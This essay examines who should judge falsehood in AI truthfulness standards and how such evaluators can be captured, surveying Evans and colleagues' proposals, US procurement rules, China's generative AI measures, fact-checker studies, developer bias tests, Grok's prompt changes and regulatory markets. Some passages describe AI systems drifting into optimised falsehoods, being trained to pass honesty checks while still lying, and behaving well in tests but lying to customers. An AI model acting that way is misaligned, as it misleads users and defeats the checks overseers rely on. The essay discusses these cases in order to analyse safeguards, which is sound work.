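# Who decides what counts as false when an AI says it: distributed truth-seeking mechanisms and their resistance to capture

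## The problem: a truth standard needs a judge, and the judge can be captured

A truthfulness standard for AI sets how truthful an AI system's statements must be, usually as a required minimum. It would apply to systems that converse in ordinary language on almost any subject, such as chatbots, sales agents and personal assistants. An evaluator, which could be a person, organization, crowd, market or another AI system, must decide whether a given statement was acceptably likely to be true. This role gives the evaluator influence over what millions of people hear from AI systems. Anyone who proposes a standard must therefore also explain how the evaluator will stay accurate and how it will resist capture by people who want something other than truth.

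### Why anyone wants a standard

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue in *Truthful AI* (2021) that training shapes which of many coherent sentences a language system produces. A system trained to sell things will drift towards sentences that lead to sales. If nothing in the training rewards truth, some of those sentences will be false, even without any intention to deceive. Evans and colleagues still call these sentences lies, because they define an AI lie as a false statement strongly optimised for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards making it true.

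A human liar can tailor a lie to one person or publish the same lie to millions, but can't easily do both. Conversational AI can, because one system can hold millions of private conversations and fit each to its listener. Its falsehoods are also harder to expose, because it can tell the truth to people who know the subject and mislead only those who don't.

Existing law is poorly suited to false statements by AI, at least as Evans and colleagues described it in 2021. Laws against fraud, defamation, perjury and the like often require an intention to deceive, proven harm, or both. Intention is hard to show in a system with no clear mental states, and the people who deployed it can plausibly say that the falsehood was an accident. Proving harm requires tracing events well beyond the statement itself, and some victims never learn they were deceived. Informal checks weaken too, because a firm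 that lies through software doesn't need human accomplices who might blow the whistle.

False statements from AI systems do damage whether or not people believe them. Suppose a medical insurer's AI system falsely tells a patient that the policy does not cover an expensive, effective treatment. A patient who believes it may go without the treatment, while one who has learnt to distrust such systems escapes that harm but also disregards everything true that they say. Checking each claim independently would help, but the work grows with every statement.

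### Truthful, honest, negligent

An AI system that sells hats might tell a customer, "This hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light," when the hat blocks only UVB, one band of ultraviolet light.

A truthful system states only what is true. The hat seller fails this test, whatever it believed. An honest system states only what it believes, so a hat seller that believed a misleading brochure and repeated its claims would be honest but untruthful. An honest system whose beliefs were all correct would also be truthful. Nobody expects perfection, so in practice "truthful" describes a system that rarely states falsehoods.

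Honesty is hard to test because it depends on what a system believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that interpretability techniques, which examine a model's internal workings, can sometimes determine what a system assesses as true, but that honesty is "operationally undefined" where they can't. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) denies that current systems can lie at all, arguing that a lie requires knowledge of the truth. A standard of truthfulness doesn't have to settle that dispute, because it compares statements with the world rather than with the speaker's beliefs. Evans and colleagues also describe a problem with honesty standards that better interpretability would not fix. If false statements earn reward and the check only catches mismatches between statement and belief, training can push the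 system towards believing the falsehoods, so that it passes the check while still making false statements.

Plain truthfulness is too strict a rule, though, because nobody knows every truth, including the evaluators. Evans and colleagues therefore apply the standard to negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. If an outside laboratory had issued a faulty report and every available source agreed with it, the hat claim would be false but not negligent. It would be negligent if the correct report was in the seller's product files, or if the developer should have supplied that report and didn't. Negligence is judged by what contemporary AI can do, because judging each system by its own abilities would let a company excuse its falsehoods by deploying a weak model.

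An evaluator could establish negligence by comparing the seller with similar systems in the same position. If nearly all of them would say something more accurate about the hat, even "I don't know", the seller was negligent. This test fails when every sales system has the same incentive to exaggerate. Alternatively, evaluators could score the statement's accuracy from 0 to 1 and have a benchmark group of AI systems, trained to approximate such scores, score it too. The statement counts as a negligent falsehood if both scores fall below a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, the hat claim would be negligent if the evaluators gave it 0.1 and the benchmark group gave it 0.2. If the benchmark group gave it 0.6, the claim would not be negligent, because competent AI systems of the day would have missed the problem too.

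All of this depends on whoever picks the threshold and supplies the 0.1. A laboratory can settle a claim about a hat. But informed people disagree about whether minimum wages raise unemployment without anyone making an obvious mistake. On questions like that, Evans and colleagues would penalise overconfident claims and allow suitably hedged ones on either side. That makes a wrong verdict less harmful, but someone still has to decide which questions count as open.

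### Certification and adjudication

Evaluators can judge a whole system against the standard before deployment (certification), or judge a challenged statement, or the system that made it, afterwards (adjudication). A certifier would question the hat seller before it served any customers, and an adjudicator would hear the complaint of the customer who got sunburnt. Either job could go to a government agency, an industry body, the company that runs an app store, or a dispersed crowd, as on Wikipedia.

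A certifier needs thorough access to the system and must test it extensively. If a system states one negligent falsehood per thousand inputs, the certifier needs thousands of inputs to estimate the rate. Simple averages also let many half-truths outweigh an outright lie. Evans and colleagues suggest scoring the falsity of each claim as (1 − accuracy)^a, where a larger exponent a gives severe falsehoods more weight. At a = 1, four claims with accuracy 0.75 count as much as one claim with accuracy 0. At a = 4, the four claims together count for one sixty-fourth as much as the one. Forethought's *Design Sketches* extends the testing of whole systems to bias, manipulation and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

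The certifier also has to make sure that the developer deploys the same system it submitted. Evans and colleagues knew of no general technical way to do this without trusting some part of the remote hardware or software. As a fallback, they suggested occasional audits, with penalties heavy enough to deter developers from switching systems.

An adjudicator needs records of what the system said and in what context, a way to gather local evidence (the hat itself, for instance), and the power to punish violations. Recording what an AI system says is far easier to accept than recording everything a person says, which would be intolerable surveillance. This is one reason Evans and colleagues think high standards would have smaller downsides when applied to machines than to people. Adjudication also examines real conversations, so it can catch a system that behaves well in tests but lies to customers.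 However, it happens only after the customer has bought the hat. Each process can catch problems the other misses, so a standard could use both.

Evaluators of either kind depend on people who may not want to help them. Frontier companies hold and protect most of the privileged information about AI systems, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) adds that developers cannot credibly evaluate their own products and that regulators rarely have the expertise to design the criteria. Even so, developers usually assess their own products. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions on evaluation and verification across sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Only four of the provisions bind anyone to an actual evaluation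 mechanism, and only two of those four apply to the company that built the model. The provisions concern AI models in general, not truthfulness specifically, but a truthfulness evaluator would start from the same weak position.

### Four routes to a harmful standard

An evaluator with all the access it needs can still do damage. Evans and colleagues name four routes to a harmful standard. Incompetent evaluators make mistakes even without outside pressure. Under ossification, past verdicts become so entrenched that new evidence no longer changes them. Under politicisation, factions fight over the verdicts. Capture, which comes in degrees, occurs when a party with aims other than truth controls an evaluator or steadily influences it.

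One route to capture can lead to another. Evans and colleagues suggest that in a politicised field, a faction might appoint sympathetic judges, human or AI, whose first verdicts favour its side. Later verdicts can inherit this bias even if nobody intends it, because evaluators may cite the early verdicts as precedent or rely on AI systems that the mechanism declared truthful while those judges were serving. The reliance on AI systems is harder to spot because the bias is in the tools, not in a cited verdict. The faction could keep winning cases for years after losing control of appointments.

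A captured certifier could insist on what Evans and colleagues call "brainwashed" systems, while a captured adjudicator could censor AI systems claim by claim. The harm would be limited because people could still say what they liked. But Evans and colleagues worry that the controls could spill over into human speech, for example if society came to expect people to have their AI assistants vouch for everything they say.

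Evans and colleagues propose sensible and fairly general safeguards. Evaluators should base verdicts on external evidence, not precedent, and keep re-examining them. AI systems should be free to state a view that the adjudicator would probably reject, provided they disclose that it would probably be rejected. Evans and colleagues are more tentative about how to structure the evaluator. Having several separate bodies would make it harder for one actor to control all of what counts as true, but each extra body is another that someone might capture. Decentralised mechanisms, such as Wikipedia or prediction markets, might resist capture better because their participants are scattered and hard to identify. The paper offers this as speculation, and the case for distributed mechanisms depends heavily on it.

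### Three ways to defeat a mechanism

A hostile party can corrupt a single verdict without taking over the whole mechanism, and this may require the fewest resources. The hat maker could bribe a juror or submit a doctored laboratory report in its own case, leaving the rest of the mechanism sound. Controlling the whole mechanism means choosing the judges, writing the rules or shaping the training of the AI systems that do the judging. That probably takes far more resources, but the controller only has to do it once to benefit in every later case.

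A hostile party can also marginalise the evaluator without changing its verdicts. The verdicts may be sound, but people ignore them, bypass them or replace the evaluator with a friendlier one. Evans and colleagues expect opponents of a standard to attack public trust in it. They point to the 2020 American presidential election, when Fox News correctly called the result for Joe Biden and lost trust among supporters of Donald Trump.

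These attacks need different defences. An appeal can correct one bad verdict, but it achieves little when the appeal judges belong to the same faction. Better procedures also can't win back an audience that has stopped listening.

### Trust has to come early

*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021), an essay on AI systems that are good at changing minds, focuses on the contest for trust. A shortage of personal attention limits persuasion by humans, since few people have a charismatic friend with hours to spare for their political education. AI companions and assistants could supply those hours. Barnes suspects that there is a "point of no return" when sufficiently persuasive systems become widespread, after which the people who control them can co-opt any attempt to assure truthfulness. Developers would have to build truthful systems, and people would have to adopt and trust them, before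 that point. Evaluators therefore face a deadline, because even a mechanism that nobody could capture would be of little use if people already trusted something else when it arrived.

Barnes also asks for better reasoning than fact-checkers usually give. Barnes says Facebook's fact checks claimed authority but offered few arguments beyond appeals to experts, and that the platform removed posts proposing a laboratory origin for COVID-19. In the essay's pessimistic scenario, companies train automated replies to counter disinformation and measure success by whether readers change their minds. This produces a system built to persuade readers of beliefs taken from experts and authorities. In the hopeful scenario, thoughtful third-party groups write the standards, and industry bodies or governments enforce them. Certified systems tend to report what different groups say instead of ruling on disputes,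 and most people are content to use them. Barnes warns that even a careful effort would struggle to avoid locking in existing biases.

The essay is a set of scenarios, not a study. Barnes gave a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would be possible well before AI capable of long-range planning, called such figures "very made-up", and rated the whole threat at perhaps a tenth of the standard worry about AI systems with misaligned goals. The argument about timing does not depend on those numbers. The bigger gap is that the essay does not explain what would keep the third-party groups thoughtful once their certificates were worth money or votes.

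### Five tests for an evaluator

The demands that Evans and colleagues and Barnes make of evaluators, together with the three kinds of attack, yield five tests for any design.

1. Accuracy. How often do the verdicts agree with what later and better evidence shows? Easy questions flatter any evaluator, so its record on contested ones needs separate attention. The evaluator must also understand a topic at least as well as the system it is judging. Otherwise it must either punish claims that it cannot check, and lose whatever the system knows, or accept them and let the system lie freely.

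2. Cost of capture. How much money would a hostile party need, and how many people would it have to win over, to turn one verdict? What would it take to turn all of them, and would outsiders notice?

3. Self-correction. When new evidence contradicts a verdict, how long does the verdict survive? It matters too whether people outside the evaluator can force a review.

4. Uptake. Do developers, platforms and users act on the verdicts, including those who dislike them?

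5. Capacity. Can the evaluator keep pace with systems that hold millions of conversations? Evans and colleagues propose tiers, with cheap software screening any mildly suspicious statement and expert panels or juries investigating a small number in depth. The software would learn to predict what a full investigation would conclude, so it would reproduce at scale any bias in the investigations it learnt from.

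## One trusted body: governments, fact-checkers and the developers themselves

The most familiar kind of evaluator is a single organisation. A government agency could certify AI systems, hear complaints about them and fine developers whose systems state negligent falsehoods, much as a medicines regulator licenses drugs and withdraws dangerous ones. Fact-checking organisations and developers already do parts of this job, though without a regulator's powers.

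### The case for a single judge

The market alone would probably supply too little truthfulness. Customers can't pay to avoid falsehoods they never notice. Research on truthful systems helps every developer, including those who didn't fund it, and much of the benefit goes to strangers through greater general trust. Evans and colleagues compare lying with corruption, which remains common in many countries even though most customers would presumably rather deal with clean companies.

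A regulator can act on all developers at once. A hat company whose AI seller sticks to the truth may lose sales to a rival whose seller exaggerates. If the law holds both to the same standard, both bear the cost of truthfulness, although Evans and colleagues concede that some companies would find the standard easier to meet than others. A regulator can also compel developers to hand over systems and records that a voluntary evaluator has to ask for. And it can set penalties above the cost of compliance, so that unscrupulous developers can't save money by breaking rules that honest ones follow.

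A single body also applies a single rule, so developers know which threshold they must meet and users know what a certificate means. The body can hire specialists in medicine, economics and law and keep them long enough to learn the work. When it makes a mistake, the injured party knows whom to sue, a higher court can overturn the verdict, and legislators can question the director, which they couldn't do with an anonymous crowd.

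But a faction that wants to control the verdicts has only one body to capture, and it may lawfully gain the power to appoint that body's director by winning an election. The case for a single body therefore depends on whether law and procedure can keep it accurate under a government that would prefer other verdicts.

### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) make the fullest legal argument for public authority in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* They worry more about "careless speech" than about wild fabrications. Careless speech consists of plausible, confident answers that contain small errors, oversimplify a complex subject or favour one school of thought. Each answer may do little harm, but over years such answers could degrade what people know and make it more uniform.

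Wachter and colleagues trace the problem to design. A language model learns to produce likely strings of text, so it is more likely to repeat claims that appear often in its training data, whether or not they are true. Human raters then reward answers that sound assertive or agree with what they already believe. The companies add disclaimers that users easily miss, while promoting the products as knowledgeable assistants. Better data and expert feedback help, but Wachter and colleagues consider voluntary fixes insufficient.

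They then look for an existing duty to tell the truth in European Union law and find only partial ones, which apply to particular professions, sectors or state institutions and seldom to private companies. Many are also vague. The most promising precedent is a German case in which the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. The case is relevant to chatbots because the company's own software composes the words in both.

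From this they propose a new duty on providers of general-purpose language models, and of commercial products built on them, to minimise careless speech. Providers would have to align their models with "ground truth", draw on plural and representative sources, and do so through open, democratic processes. The duty concerns how a company designs its system, so it is closer to certification than to adjudication. That limits the damage a captured enforcer could do, because it would review sources and design goals rather than strike out individual sentences.

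Wachter and colleagues themselves argue that removing all half-truths before deployment would require a "ground truth", an exhaustive and widely accepted body of knowledge, and they doubt that anyone could assemble one. Drawing on plural sources is a reasonable substitute on open questions. On settled questions, representing every school of thought would introduce errors, so somebody must still decide which questions are settled. An open process makes that decision more legitimate, but a majority can still be wrong about scientific facts.

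### Safeguards, and the rule about caveats

Evans and colleagues propose procedures that any such decision-maker could adopt. The challenged AI system and the people behind it could present evidence for the disputed statement. In at least some cases, the evaluators would explain in detail how they reached their verdict and publish as much of the exchange as possible. Because evidence takes priority over precedent, many verdicts would be provisional, and evaluators could reverse a penalty if the statement later turned out to be true.

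A court could run this way, and it would be much better than a ministry that issues verdicts without reasons. The procedures would expose a careless judge fairly quickly, but they would do less against a judge determined to favor the faction that appointed them, who could hear both sides, publish a long opinion and still rule for that faction.

The more ambitious safeguard is the caveat rule, which lets an AI system state almost any opinion if it expresses suitable uncertainty. Even a flat-Earth claim would pass if the system added that almost every scientist disagrees. The test is how far the wording invites the listener to defer. "God is exactly 72% likely to exist" is a confident claim despite the probability, because it implies that further evidence would hardly change the number. If a standard bans an opinion regardless of its caveats, Evans and colleagues regard that as a warning sign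 that the standard is going wrong.

They see two risks. AI systems might add too many caveats to every answer, although irritated users would push developers to use fewer. A system skilled at deception might also mislead people while sounding unsure. To address this, the standard could require a system to state the consensus view whenever it contradicts that view.

A harder objection is that people disagree about what is controversial. A committed partisan may see the other side's view as bad faith or hate speech, and a polite caveat won't change that. An evaluator under pressure from that partisan would then reject the view even with the caveat.

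The rule answers part of this objection, because a system that hedges is safe whether or not the question is open. The evaluator's classification matters only when a system speaks confidently. But by declaring a settled question open, a captured evaluator could still force every AI system to hedge a plain fact, such as the link between smoking and cancer. Evans and colleagues suggest treating a question as settled when the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly agree, but the tobacco industry would have disputed who had investigated thoroughly.

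### "Truth-seeking" in American procurement

The United States government has been writing a truth standard into its contracts since 2025. In *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only large language models built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

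The first principle is close to what Evans and colleagues would want. But the order's statement of purpose treats DEI as a threat to truth, and counts the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI. Psychologists disagree about how far unconscious bias affects behaviour. The order partly settles that question before any evaluator sees the evidence, because it classes the concept with a dogma.

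The order applies only to what the government buys. Agencies must allow for technical limitations and give vendors latitude in how they comply. Vendors can satisfy the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) turned the order into instructions for federal agencies. Vought directs the White House Office of Management and Budget, which oversees those agencies. Each agency judges for itself whether a model complies, mostly from documents the vendor supplies. It must request at least the acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, guidance for users and a channel for complaints. It may also ask for system prompts, benchmark scores and the results of bias tests.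 Agency staff must have a way to report outputs that violate the principles, and an agency can end the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. National security systems are exempt, though the memo encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the director decides otherwise.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) shows what this means in a contract clause.

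1. The contractor warrants that it used reasonable processes to promote factual output, and documents the subjects on which the system is less reliable.
2. The contractor tests the system for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias on test suites that the government approves. Where feasible these include prompt pairs, which put matching requests from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a tax rise and an essay against it.
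3. The contractor rechecks compliance every year and gives notice of material changes to the model.
4. If the government "reasonably determines" that the contractor has materially failed, it sends a notice and sets a period for correction.
5. If the contractor doesn't correct the failure in time, the government may withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure against the company or pursue termination.

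This clause has more specific tests for neutrality than for truth. Its truth provisions mainly cover process and paperwork. They set no maximum rate of falsehoods, although department buyers should separately include minimum accuracy thresholds in their requirements. No independent body decides whether the contractor has failed to comply, so a contractor who disagrees must use the ordinary routes for disputing a federal contract.

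The meaning of neutrality has also changed from one document to the next. Vought and the Department of Energy both left out the words "such as DEI" when they restated the principle. The words returned in the first draft of a clause for the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government. That draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was meant for all of GSA's contracts for AI capabilities. *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, reports that the draft named DEI as an ideological dogma and let the government suspend a system until any problems were resolved to the government's satisfaction.

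Industry objected and won some procedural protection. The June revision required written notice and a chance to correct a failure before termination, and capped what a vendor would owe for removing a system (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*). In August, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still had serious complaints, including about the unbiased AI principles (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA issued the clause around the start of October in a form that buyers could use at once, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

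The Pentagon followed with a memo on 20 October, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The memo gave buyers three templates for choosing transparency requirements, requesting documents from vendors and writing the contract. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, which relied on Harper's reporting, noted that compliance was mandatory and that the first practical test would be solicitations using the new language. The record up to late October 2026 therefore consists mostly of rules and templates, with little evidence of how an agency would treat a model that gave an accurate but unwelcome answer.

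Within days of the order, the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, predicted that tying contracts to an agency's own definition of "truth-seeking" would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. A commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expressed doubt that one standard of truth could cover systems that help with research, creative work and decisions. It noted that a model can be 99% accurate within the bounds of its training data and still mislead because the data are biased or lack context.

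The Brennan Center's prediction remains unproven, but the structure gives it some support. The judgements are spread across dozens of agencies, but the agency heads all answer to the same president. A future president could keep the phrase "truth-seeking" and quickly replace DEI with some other dogma. Winning a presidential election is hard, but every four years it gives someone the power to capture this evaluator.

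### Accuracy and loyalty in one rule: China

China's rules reach much further, because they cover generative AI services offered to the public, not just those the government buys. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. An earlier draft would have required generated content to be "true and accurate". The final version more realistically requires providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability.

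The same article requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

A 2024 technical document, TC260-003, set numerical thresholds for the assessment. Developers had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of sampled answers had to be acceptable. A second bank held questions that the model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of those sampled. To discourage evasion, the document also required that the model refuse no more than 5% of a third set of questions, which it ought to answer.

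This is impressive administration, with a clear rule, tests that can be automated and results that developers can't ignore. But a mandatory refusal rate is the warning sign that Evans and colleagues describe, because adding caveats doesn't make a forbidden answer acceptable. The law gave the evaluator political aims from the beginning, so nobody had to capture it. The American rules are far milder, since they bind only companies that sell to the government and let users ask for partisan answers. Still, both governments put a demand for accuracy and a political demand in the same instrument and made the same officials responsible for both.

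### The record of professional fact-checkers

Professional fact-checkers can be independent of the state, and they have published many thousands of verdicts. A first test of their reliability is whether they agree with one another.

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim 2018) compared two American outlets, PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker. The outlets rarely checked the same statement. When they did, they agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on middle ratings such as "half true" and "mostly false".

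Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable result in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*. They collected 22,349 articles that PolitiFact and Snopes, another American outlet, published between 2016 and 2022, and found 749 claims that both had checked. The ratings matched for about seven in ten. Most of the differences were small, or arose because the outlets had checked slightly different versions of a claim or the same claim at different times. After allowing for these, they found one real conflict.

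The two studies are compatible because Snopes checks many internet rumours, which are often plainly true or false, while Lim looked at statements by politicians, who have a professional incentive to make claims that fall somewhere in between. Both studies also found little overlap in what the outlets checked. The choice of claims matters because an evaluator can mislead readers with accurate verdicts alone, by checking one party's worst statements and the other party's best.

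Fact-checkers also use discretion in interpreting claims. Critics point to two PolitiFact verdicts from 2021. Donald Trump said that there had been "no guns whatsoever" at the Capitol riot, and Joe Biden said that vaccinated people "cannot" spread COVID-19. Both claims were false if taken literally, because there were exceptions. The critics complain that PolitiFact held Trump to the literal meaning but treated Biden's claim as an exaggeration. A defender can answer that "whatsoever" signals that Trump meant the claim literally, but a critic can reply that "cannot" is even stronger because it rules out the possibility of spread.

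Evans and colleagues would make this choice explicit by separating interpretation from evaluation. One process lists the possible meanings of a statement and weights each by how likely listeners are to understand it that way. Another scores each meaning for accuracy, and the statement's score is the weighted sum. Suppose that "there were no guns" scores 0 when taken literally and 0.7 when taken to mean "very few guns". If 40% of listeners take it literally, the statement scores 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is above a threshold of 0.3. If 80% do, it scores 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, which is below the threshold. The evidence about guns is the same in both cases, so whoever sets the weights decides the verdict. But others can check the weights by surveying listeners, while they can't check a fact-checker's unstated interpretation of what a politician meant.

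Defenders of fact-checkers respond to such examples by arguing that any body that issues thousands of verdicts will get some wrong, and that a list of its worst mistakes is weak evidence of its overall accuracy. A fair test would compare all its verdicts, including the easy ones, with what an alternative would have produced. AI systems say false things about many uncontroversial subjects, so an evaluator that was reliable only on those would still be useful.

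This is right, but agreement between fact-checkers can't supply the missing comparison. Outlets that consult the same experts will make correlated errors, so they can agree and still be wrong. Facebook's removal of posts about the origin of COVID-19, which Barnes criticised, shows how shared reliance on authorities can fail. Facebook began removing the posts in February 2021 and stopped in May, after scientists and governments had begun to take a laboratory origin more seriously. The correction took over three months and came from the company that had made the rule. A good average on easy questions would also do little to reassure someone worried about capture, since a faction has no reason to corrupt verdicts on uncontested facts such as the boiling point of water.

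### Developers as judges of their own models

Two developers have published tests of political bias in their own models. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded with various political slants. An AI grader looked for faults such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more fully than another or dismissing the user's view. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. At the 2.5 billion prompts a day the company reported in mid-2025, that could still mean up to 250,000 such answers daily.

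*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics to compare how helpfully each model treated the two sides. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94% for even-handedness, slightly behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% and xAI's Grok 4 at 96%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. One of Anthropic's models did the main grading, but the company repeated it with other graders, including GPT-5, and released the materials for outsiders to rerun the test.

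Publishing a table in which competitors rank first is some evidence of good faith. But the companies chose the topics, defined the faults and decided what to release. Their tests also measure balance rather than truth, so a model that wrote equally warm essays arguing that the Earth is round and that it is flat would score very well. A certifier can use such results as a starting point, and American agencies now rely on documents like these.

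Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI builds into the social network X, shows what an owner can do when nobody else has to agree. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, and promised to publish its prompts and tighten its review of them.

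In July xAI itself instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI deleted the instruction, apologised and blamed an update to the code surrounding the model. The same week, Musk publicly objected when Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and promised a fix. The next day Grok named low birth rates instead. The New York Times (2025), in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, put political questions to Grok under successive versions of its prompt and found that by 11 July the changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right.

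Some of those answers may have become more accurate, since moving to the right doesn't in itself make an answer less true. But the episode shows that an owner can change a model's verdicts for every user at once with a few sentences in a prompt. Outsiders caught the crudest changes within days because Grok repeated its instructions or behaved absurdly. Publishing prompts makes that kind of tampering easier to spot, but an owner could get the same result quietly by altering the training data, which no published prompt would reveal.

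## Several competing bodies

Grok's owner could change its answers overnight because nobody else had to agree. If developers or users could choose among several evaluators, a faction that took over one would not control the rest, and people could leave an evaluator they no longer trusted. Competition might also lower costs and produce better tests. Whether competition would keep the verdicts accurate depends largely on who chooses the evaluator and who pays.

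### Certificates and separate roles

Evans and colleagues describe a voluntary version in which an evaluator offers certificates of truthfulness, developers apply for them, and companies display them to customers. The hat company would apply if customers preferred certified sellers. The same evaluator could hear complaints about what the seller said and withdraw the certificate if the falsehoods continued. The scheme works only if customers notice certificates and care about them.

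An app store could admit only certified systems, so that customers would not have to check certification themselves. Evans and colleagues think such "walled gardens" may matter more once many developers can build plausible conversational systems, because some will meet the demand for lying AI and national laws may not reach them.

Certification and adjudication could also go to different bodies, so that a faction would have to capture both. Evans and colleagues suggest a third body, similar to a consumer protection group, that tries to provoke deployed systems into stating falsehoods and publishes the results. This would make it harder for a developer to get one system certified and deploy another, and it would find cases for the adjudicator. The bodies would also expose one another's mistakes. If the adjudicator kept upholding complaints against a certified system, outsiders would know that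 either the certifier or the adjudicator was doing something wrong.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes a mandatory version, designed for AI safety in general. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators, which may be businesses or non-profits. Every company must hire one, but can choose which and switch later. The private regulator works out how to achieve the outcome, and can demand data, impose technical requirements and collect fines. The government checks whether each regulator's clients achieve the outcome, and can suspend or revoke the regulator's licence if they don't.

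For truthfulness, the government might require sales systems to state at most one negligent falsehood per thousand answers. One regulator might question the hat seller at length before launch, while another might use software to check its conversations every night. The hat company would pick the cheaper or less disruptive service. In theory it couldn't pick a laxer one, because every regulator must reach the same outcome to keep its licence. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later statement of the proposal, describes the regulators' job as translating the government's outcomes into technical requirements.

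Clark and Hadfield hope that profits would draw engineers and investment into regulation, which public budgets rarely do. Officials might have to watch 5 or 10 regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and each regulator would have a reason to report rivals that cheated. In a somewhat similar programme for medical devices, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single audit by an approved private auditor, and officials accompany some auditors to check their work. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, though Clark and Hadfield thought it too early to tell how well it worked.

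The proposal fits truthfulness less well than it fits cars. A government can count crashes without settling any deep disagreement about what a crash is. To count negligent falsehoods, it needs its own judge of what is false, which puts a single body back in charge, one level above the competing regulators. A government that regarded unconscious bias as a dogma could write that into the required outcome, and every licensed regulator would have to enforce it. Regulatory markets therefore distribute the testing but leave the definition of a falsehood in one place. Evans and colleagues recommend them as a remedy for expensive, clumsy regulation, and they are easier to justify on those grounds than as a defence against capture.

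The government also has to reward the regulators sensibly. *Both eyes open* (2023) models populations of private regulators and AI companies, with a government setting the regulators' incentives. It warns against rewarding regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Companies would learn to adjust their behaviour to how hard the regulators were looking, which would leave regulators little reason to invest in better detection. The paper recommends rewarding regulators by default and withholding the reward when they miss something they should have caught. Applying this to truthfulness would again require someone to know which false statements the regulators had missed.

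### How much safer are five bodies than one?

Evans and colleagues expect that adding more bodies makes it harder to control all of them but more likely that at least one is captured. Both points are right, and a short calculation shows when each matters.

Suppose there are five bodies, each with a 0.2 probability of capture, and that the capture of one doesn't affect the others. The probability that all five stay free is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the probability of at least one capture is 0.67. The probability that three or more fall is

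10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.06.

With a single body, the probability of capture would be 0.2. With five, the capture of at least one would be more than three times as likely, but the capture of a majority would be less than a third as likely.

The relevant figure depends on how many certificates a developer needs. The table gives the probability that captured bodies alone could certify a lying system.

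| Certificates required | Each body's risk is 0.2 | Each body's risk is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The only body's | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Any one of five | 0.67 | over 0.99 |
| Any three of five | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| All five | 0.0003 | 0.33 |

Requiring all five certificates lets any captured body block a truthful system. If each body has a 0.2 risk of capture, the probability that at least one is captured is again 0.67. A majority rule is a reasonable compromise when most bodies are sound, but it does worse than a single body when most are not.

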